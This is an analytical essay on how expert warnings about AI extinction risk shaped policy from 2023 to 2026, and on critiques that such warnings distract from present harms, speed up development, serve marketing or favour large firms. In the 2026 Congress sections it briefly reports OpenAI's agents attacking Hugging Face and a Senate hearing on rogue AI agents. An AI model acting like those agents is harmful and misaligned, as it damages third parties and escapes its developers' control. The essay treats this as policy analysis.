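Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement to the European Parliament less than four months after its publication (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). According to ANSA (2023), she then proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one that advises governments about climate change. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same statement in a speech in October 2023. He added that nobody should lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never materialise.

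Both leaders quoted the statement correctly, which was easy because it is one sentence long and contains no numbers. Longer or older warnings are easier to misread. For example, at a US Senate hearing with Sam Altman on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 line that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

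*No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces how the median answer of 10% to ESPAI's 2022 question about losing control of AI became a slogan. The technology critic Tristan Harris wrote on his website that "half of AI researchers" saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. Max Tegmark then wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

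Both men described half of the people who answered one question as half of all researchers, although 83% of those invited had not taken part. Both also left out permanent disempowerment. Tegmark omitted the part about control as well, and the median answer without it was only 5%.

The article also overreaches in objecting that the figure rests on a 4% response rate. The survey's response rate was 17%, but only some respondents received this question, so about 170 people answered it, or 4% of those invited. AI Impacts responds to such criticism by pointing out that everyone who completes the survey also gets a similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave those outcomes at least a 10% chance. Harris would have been roughly right if he had said "about half of the researchers who replied" and described the outcome accurately.

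The 10% figure that Aaron Scher gave TVW viewers in November 2026 was at least correct for the 2024 survey round. But the viewers had no way of knowing that the answers were almost two years old or that nine in ten invitees had not replied.

Politicians seem to prefer citing experts' authority to citing survey figures. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Bernie Sanders telling the Senate in December that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world" say we cannot control the technology. His statement is accurate, but it would also be accurate if most other experts disagreed.

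### From the 2023 letters to Bletchley Park

The strongest evidence that expert warnings affected the policy agenda is the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement.

Sunak had taken up the subject before the statement, however. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. G7 leaders had agreed a few days earlier to work together on AI. The statement therefore cannot have introduced Sunak to the idea. It could have come from the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, the release of ChatGPT, or the company heads, who could make their case to him in person. The statement may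 have made a summit about safety easier to defend, and Sunak used it for that purpose in his October speech.

Events in Washington followed a similar sequence. Altman testified at a Senate hearing two weeks before the statement, and Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified at another in July, after it. The senators had already begun their inquiry when the statement came out, so it most plausibly affected who testified and how seriously the committee took them.

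When Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told reporters that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed did not claim that the film led to the order, but his account shows that politicians' concern about AI can come from sources other than expert warnings.

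The Bletchley summit also gave worried experts a lasting official role. Leaders who met there mandated the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio, who signed both 2023 texts, chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated people to its advisory panel. Its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who have criticised extinction estimates. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI, such as misuse and loss of control, and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. It also uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, so expert surveys now reach governments through an official document.

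The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence, which they are not required to act on.

### What local officials thought

The survey of local American officials by Hatz and colleagues is the best measure of how politicians' views changed over this period. The team surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the first round and 504 in the second.

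| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is unlikely to be due to chance, because samples of this size give it a margin of error of about six points. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16.

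The officials' other answers give some hints about whether the letters or ChatGPT influenced them more. Most expected AI to bring more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%), weaker data security (64%) and more political polarisation (59%). The extinction statement is not about these problems, and anyone who had read about chatbots and deepfakes could have expected them too. Few of the officials had control over AI policy. Only 30% thought their local government was likely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make any.

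Hatz and colleagues report that state legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, and enacted 14 of them. Many of the new laws dealt with police use of AI, privacy, or deepfakes in political advertising. This suggests that the extinction statement was not the main influence on state law that year, since more of the laws would probably then have concerned the most powerful systems.

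### What the experts asked for and what they got

| Text | What it asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, with a government moratorium if companies refused | Neither happened |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating the risk of extinction as a global priority | Summits and an international report, but no agreed test of what counts as a priority |
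| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition | A bill in each house of Congress, neither enacted |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The means to slow AI progress deliberately | No federal law providing them |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and global cooperation | Some evaluators at work, on terms the companies set |

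The pause letter did not bring about the pause it called for. It may have met Tegmark's own goals, since he says he never expected an immediate pause. But a campaigner who calls for a moratorium while hoping to start a discussion can claim success if any discussion follows.

The warnings may have influenced some laws more than this table suggests. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, two years before either letter, and that draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The final law, which the European Parliament approved in 2024, puts extra duties on the developers of the most powerful of these models. Legislators were still negotiating when von der Leyen spoke, and Mangin notes in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* that the next round was due on 2 October 2023. The warnings could therefore have affected the final law, but the Parliament and member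 states had started adding such rules before the extinction statement, and ChatGPT had made the gap in the draft obvious.

In California, expert support failed to get one AI safety bill enacted but may have helped a later, milder one. In 2024 Hinton, Bengio and Russell backed a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of academics, and in 2025 he signed another of Wiener's bills, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Experts influenced this law through the report as well as through public warnings, but it requires much less of companies than the first bill's expert backers had wanted.

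### The autumn of 2026 in Congress

The most direct claim that a warning had moved American legislators concerns Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that two days later, people with knowledge of the talks told Semafor his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill. The senators working on it were Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate majority leader. The sources were anonymous and may have wanted the bill to sound urgent, but they named a cause within days, before anyone had time to construct an explanation in hindsight.

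Other accounts describe a sudden demand for information among lawmakers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the odds of catastrophe had become a "gut-level question" for them. Nate Soares had arranged to meet one House member, but about six came through the room, asking questions such as how much time was left. Zvi Mowshowitz, who relays this story, also describes a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. A spectator he quotes said that senators knew the details of the Hugging Face attack, and that one asked whether Congress should simply outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

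Soares and Mowshowitz both want Congress to act, so they may have noticed encouraging signs more readily than discouraging ones. But their accounts suggest how the attack and the warnings worked together. The attack led to the hearing, and the witnesses who explained the attack included safety researchers who had been warning about such behaviour for years.

The dates of the bills are a reason not to give the September warnings too much credit. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists what members of Congress had proposed by November. One of the most far-reaching bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act, dates from June, before "Pacing the Frontier", the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic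 risk. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

The contents of the bills also point to different causes. Proposals for a "kill switch", security standards for AI agents and liability for hacking respond closely to what OpenAI's agents did. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in late September, is much closer to what the experts had requested. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that the bill would stop companies training advanced systems until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. It would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that GPT-4 probably exceeded, and some violations would carry prison sentences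 of up to 20 years. In substance, the bill makes the same demand as the 2023 letter did three and a half years earlier.

Introducing a bill takes little effort, and Congress passed none of these bills before the election. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone.

### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

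On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman agreed, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Geoffrey Irving thought this was not enough. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own.

Later that month Donald Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, so it let the government respond without imposing a duty on anyone. It relies mainly on measures such as internal and external auditors, though AP notes that it leaves room for regulation later. The White House would be unlikely to have arranged a signing ceremony if people had not been worried about AI, so the accord is evidence that the subject had reached the top of the agenda.

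The usefulness of the promises depends on what evaluators get to see. Anthropic says it is giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like that of employees. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. When METR published its findings in November, Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence on commercial grounds, which a bank cannot do to its examiner's findings.

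Trump has refused to go further. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites his opposition to regulation as a reason consensus was hard to reach. He has signed orders to limit state rules on AI, and Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. He argues that America has to beat China. Higher estimates of extinction risk don't rebut this argument, because someone who accepts the danger may still want America to build the technology first. His administration has taken some steps to examine the risks. Developers let intelligence agencies examine new models before release, again voluntarily, and in October a new federal Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on the risks, including loss of control.

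### Campaign money and data centres

Both sides spent money in the midterm campaign. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the fund had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October. It spent $8.2 million of this opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on advanced AI. Bores lost, but to a candidate who later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The fund also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the kill-switch bill.

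*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million. This figure is not directly comparable with Leading the Future's, because it covers a whole movement rather than a single fund and its affiliates. The safety money is partly a result of expert concern, since some of the donors are AI researchers. But Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave to candidates in both parties, said he gave because he feared Leading the Future would frighten politicians into silence. Expert concern also affected spending on the other side, where objections from OpenAI's own staff helped persuade Brockman to withdraw a planned second gift of $25 million. Companies were on both sides too. Public First, a fund backed by Anthropic, gave another $3 million to a group supporting Wiener, who won a seat in the House.

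Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This looks like a dramatic change from September, when AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, but the exit poll did not make people choose between issues, and it combined AI with data centres. Many voters dislike data centres for reasons unconnected with extinction. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, says that about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres passed, and that the voters' main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. (Crowell & Moring count more than 40 successful measures.)

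Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll from the week after Coxon resigned, in which 48% of Americans favoured a pause and 31% opposed it. Among Republicans, 44% were in favour and 40% opposed, which gives a Republican member of Congress little reason to defy the president.

### What the new Congress could pass

By December, lawmakers had started preparing for the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties, with Moran among the leaders, had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, and might proceed without her Republican co-author.

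New survey results could also affect policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This finding is more useful to legislators than an extinction estimate because it concerns what to do. It came too late to influence the election, and it seems inconsistent with ESPAI's 2024 round, in which only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic. Opinion may have changed since then, or the two surveys may have asked different people different questions.

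Votes in Congress will affect policy more than surveys will. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members. They will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override him, assuming everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

A bill that Trump would sign is therefore the more likely route. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026. In it, the White House asks for laws to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Congress could pass such a law partly because of the alarm of 2026, but the law could still do very little about the danger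 that Coxon and his colleagues described.

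## Whether warnings draw attention from present harms or speed up development

Critics of extinction warnings often allege that they have two side effects. One is crowding out, in which present harms lose attention or money because extinction risk receives more. The other is acceleration, in which talk of how powerful AI could become encourages people to build it sooner. Some critics add that AI companies welcome both effects.

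### The claim that extinction is a distraction

The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in a reply that Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute published on 31 March (DAIR 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these and steered the debate towards imaginary digital minds. They wanted people to discuss the harms from exploiting workers, taking data to train AI, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They called for laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

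Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The reply was a little unfair in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Even Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist who attacked the letter in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, credited it with identifying job losses and misinformation as risks.

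The complaint that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms soon spread. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

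O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL similarly recommend, based on their survey, that policymakers work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Asked to choose AI's negative effects from a list, researchers and the British public agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The recommendation is a view about priorities and doesn't depend on whether warnings about extinction have taken money from other causes.

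The same survey contains a little evidence on whether the two kinds of worry compete. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to name privacy, a present harm (5% against 2%). They were much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%), one of DAIR's main concerns.

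### What people think after reading about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether warnings make people care less about present harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned some participants to read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

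Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024: 3,000 Americans | May 2024: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | June 2024: 4,800 Americans |
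|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If warnings distracted people, these numbers should be negative, and only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data, and with that many, three or four would pass the usual significance test by chance. After correcting for this, only the +0.18 remained significant, though the −0.42 narrowly missed. The June experiment tested for that fall again with a larger sample and found none. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

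The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. But participants in the June experiment still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the participants never had to choose between problems, whereas a foundation that spends a dollar on one cannot spend it on another. Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Researchers could test for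 a trade-off more directly by asking participants to divide a fixed sum among charities after reading the headlines.

### News, grants and laws

Journalists have limited space, so warnings could crowd present harms out of news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analysed English-language reporting from 27 countries. Societal risks, especially economic and political ones, received the most coverage, followed by risks to legal rights, risks to people's thinking, and unsafe content. Existential risk came fifth of six categories, ahead of environmental harm. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave misinformation more prominence than academic papers on AI risk did.

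So extinction had not come to dominate the news by 2025. It could still have displaced some stories about other harms, and campaigners against data-centre pollution might object that their issue ranked last. Both analyses predate Jacob Coxon's resignation, which probably changed the mix of stories for at least a few weeks.

Grants are a more direct test. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and DAIR depend on foundation funding, and both received new money from the Ford Foundation a few months after the extinction statement.

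| Recipient | Ford Foundation grant in 2021 | Ford Foundation grant in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |

The League's new grant was nearly four times as large per year as its old one, and DAIR's was about two-thirds larger. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without setting a timetable. Funding therefore did not collapse immediately, but the grants might have been larger still without the warnings, and Ford may have settled some of its plans before the letters appeared.

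The donors who pay for most safety research would probably not have given the money to groups like DAIR. Many of them come from effective altruism, where the usual alternatives are global health, animal welfare and pandemics. If AI risk has displaced other work there, it is more likely to be work on malaria than on biased algorithms. For example, when 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence, it had to give less effort to other problems.

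*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises, one of which is that talk of existential risk leads politicians to focus their proposed laws on future AI. It judges the argument largely unsupported because attention to immediate harms had not fallen, and in some cases had grown. That reasoning is incomplete, because attention can grow and still be less than it would have been without the warnings. But US policy in 2023 does not appear to have neglected present harms. Joe Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as safety. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it comprehensive, though she had warned of distraction that same month. Many of that year's state laws also concerned existing harms.

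International meetings are a better example for the critics. At Bletchley Park, three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects close to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. When the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy and copyright in 2026, its editors may also have expected others to cover them. Judging whether these choices crowded out work on those subjects requires checking whether anyone else took it up.

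By the autumn of 2026 it had become harder to separate present harms from speculative ones. A Senate subcommittee spent about two and a half hours on rogue AI agents, time it could have spent on discriminatory hiring software. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face, so the senators were discussing an actual event as well as possible future ones. Researchers could test whether warnings crowd out present harms in Congress by sorting its hearings by subject and checking whether those on bias, labour and privacy became rarer after each wave of warnings, compared with their earlier trend. If those hearings became more common, that would be evidence against crowding out.

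### Whether warnings speed up AI

A warning that AI could overpower humanity also implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. Some people may decide to build it because they believe it will be that powerful. A founder might expect to be more careful than her rivals, an investor might expect large profits, and a government might fear that another country will build it first.

The best evidence that warnings speed up development comes from founders. OpenAI began partly because its founders feared what someone else would do with AI. *OpenAI email archives* collects messages that became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to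 do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

Musk, who wanted a rival to Google, testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). In a later email, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's other founders, told Musk that OpenAI's aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They said he feared one under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, but that the structure he wanted could make Musk himself a dictator.

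Altman has also credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has spent most of his career warning about superintelligence. In February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Alton's *The end is nigh* gives some support to the claim about DeepMind, reporting that Yudkowsky played a role in introducing the company's founders to their first funder.

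Altman's tweet is weaker evidence than it looks. He was writing about Yudkowsky, who had publicly attacked companies like his, and readers disagreed about how he meant it. The tweet would have worked as a joke at Yudkowsky's expense even if it was only half true. The emails are more reliable because Altman wrote them at the time and did not expect strangers to read them, though he was also trying to win Musk's support. Musk's complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Elon Musk alleges OpenAI was a bait and switch scheme*, alleges that Altman saw Musk's fear of AI as an opportunity.

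If everything Altman said is true, warnings helped to start two important companies, which is a serious harm if those companies made AI more dangerous. But this would not show that AI arrived sooner overall, because that depends on what Google and others would have done without OpenAI. Altman himself assumed that somebody would build the technology. Musk might also have found another reason to start a company if Page had been more polite. One commenter on the emails argues that people like Musk want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else, so they would have found something to criticize about the competition anyway.

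The people whom warnings discouraged from working on AI are much harder to count. If a student read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and decided not to enter the field, there is probably no public record of that decision, such as a company or emails released by a court. Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google is a visible exception. Nobody has estimated the net effect of warnings, which would require subtracting the work that such people would have done, and the delays that safety rules cause, from the work that the warnings inspired. The cases also come from private arguments and books, and OpenAI began before ESPAI existed, so they are weak evidence about the effect of publishing a survey or collecting signatures.

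The evidence on investors is even thinner. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes a claim that wealthy countries' existential framing of AI intensifies investment in the digital economy, but supporting that claim would require investment figures. Hoes and Gilardi's result fits the first step of the argument, since their headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that this makes anyone want to buy shares in AI companies. An experiment could test this by showing a warning to a random half of a group of professional investors and asking all of them to value the same AI company.

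Lawmakers can see the same danger as a reason to speed up AI development or to slow it down. According to a spectator quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, one senator at the hearing on rogue agents said that China was not concerned with human life, which would be a reason to hurry. Another gave a reason to slow down, arguing that China's government would never let such agents run wild and that the two countries were therefore "not really in a race".

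### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company could use a warning as marketing, or a sincere warning could help its sales by accident. The company's motive and the warning's effect on sales therefore need separate evidence.

The main reply to the charge that the warnings are marketing is that companies discourage their own staff from speaking. Mowshowitz writes that most of the people in Palisade's interviews were former employees because current ones face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to talk, especially at Anthropic. The most worried feel they have to resign first.

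The resignations are good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, including those from Coxon and others who left. They are less persuasive about the executives who signed the extinction statement while continuing to run the companies. A company might be happy for its chief executive to talk about the power of future systems but unhappy for an engineer to describe a recent failure, and companies normally control who speaks in their marketing too.

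The warnings also seem bad for business, at least politically. Mowshowitz reports that large majorities of voters in both parties want immediate government action, that the heads of AI companies have become less popular than politicians, and that California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. However, the subpoena was about the Hugging Face attack, which would have caused trouble for OpenAI even without warnings about extinction. Customers may also react differently from voters. To test the claim that warnings are marketing, a researcher would need to check whether companies gain more customers or investment after their staff give a warning than similar companies whose staff said nothing.

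Critics who allege commercial motives also disagree about which companies the warnings served. Spinellis argued that the pause letter mainly targeted OpenAI and would give its competitors time to catch up, including some that employed people who signed. Musk, who signed it, announced his own AI company that July. Other critics thought the extinction statement, which Altman signed, served OpenAI. Both could be right, since these were different texts. But a critic who would see self-interest whether or not a company signed has not said what evidence would change his mind.

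### Whether they lead to rules that favour large firms

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. In this case, large AI companies would encourage fear of AI to get safety rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

If the capture theory is right, large companies should support strict rules, and those rules should weigh more heavily on small firms. The record on support is mixed. OpenAI's president helped to pay for Leading the Future, which campaigns against regulation, while Anthropic backed a fund on the other side. Anthropic's funding fits the capture theory, but one would also expect it from a company that believes its own warnings.

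The rules fit the theory of regulatory capture badly. California's 2025 law applies to large developers, and the EU's extra duties apply to the makers of the most powerful models. Most of these requirements don't apply to a start-up that fine-tunes a small model. A law with a low threshold, or an expensive licence for every developer, would be much better evidence of capture.

Internal documents could prove the charge, and the lawsuit between Musk and Altman has made many of them public. In 2015 Altman wrote that his proposed project would "aggressively support all regulation". He had no company to protect then, but he was writing to Musk, who wanted regulation. An October 2022 email, which Willison quotes, is more damaging. In it Altman told OpenAI's board that releasing a model for anyone to use would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new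 efforts to get funded". He was certainly thinking about how to hold back competitors, but the email is about giving away a model and concerns neither a warning nor a law.
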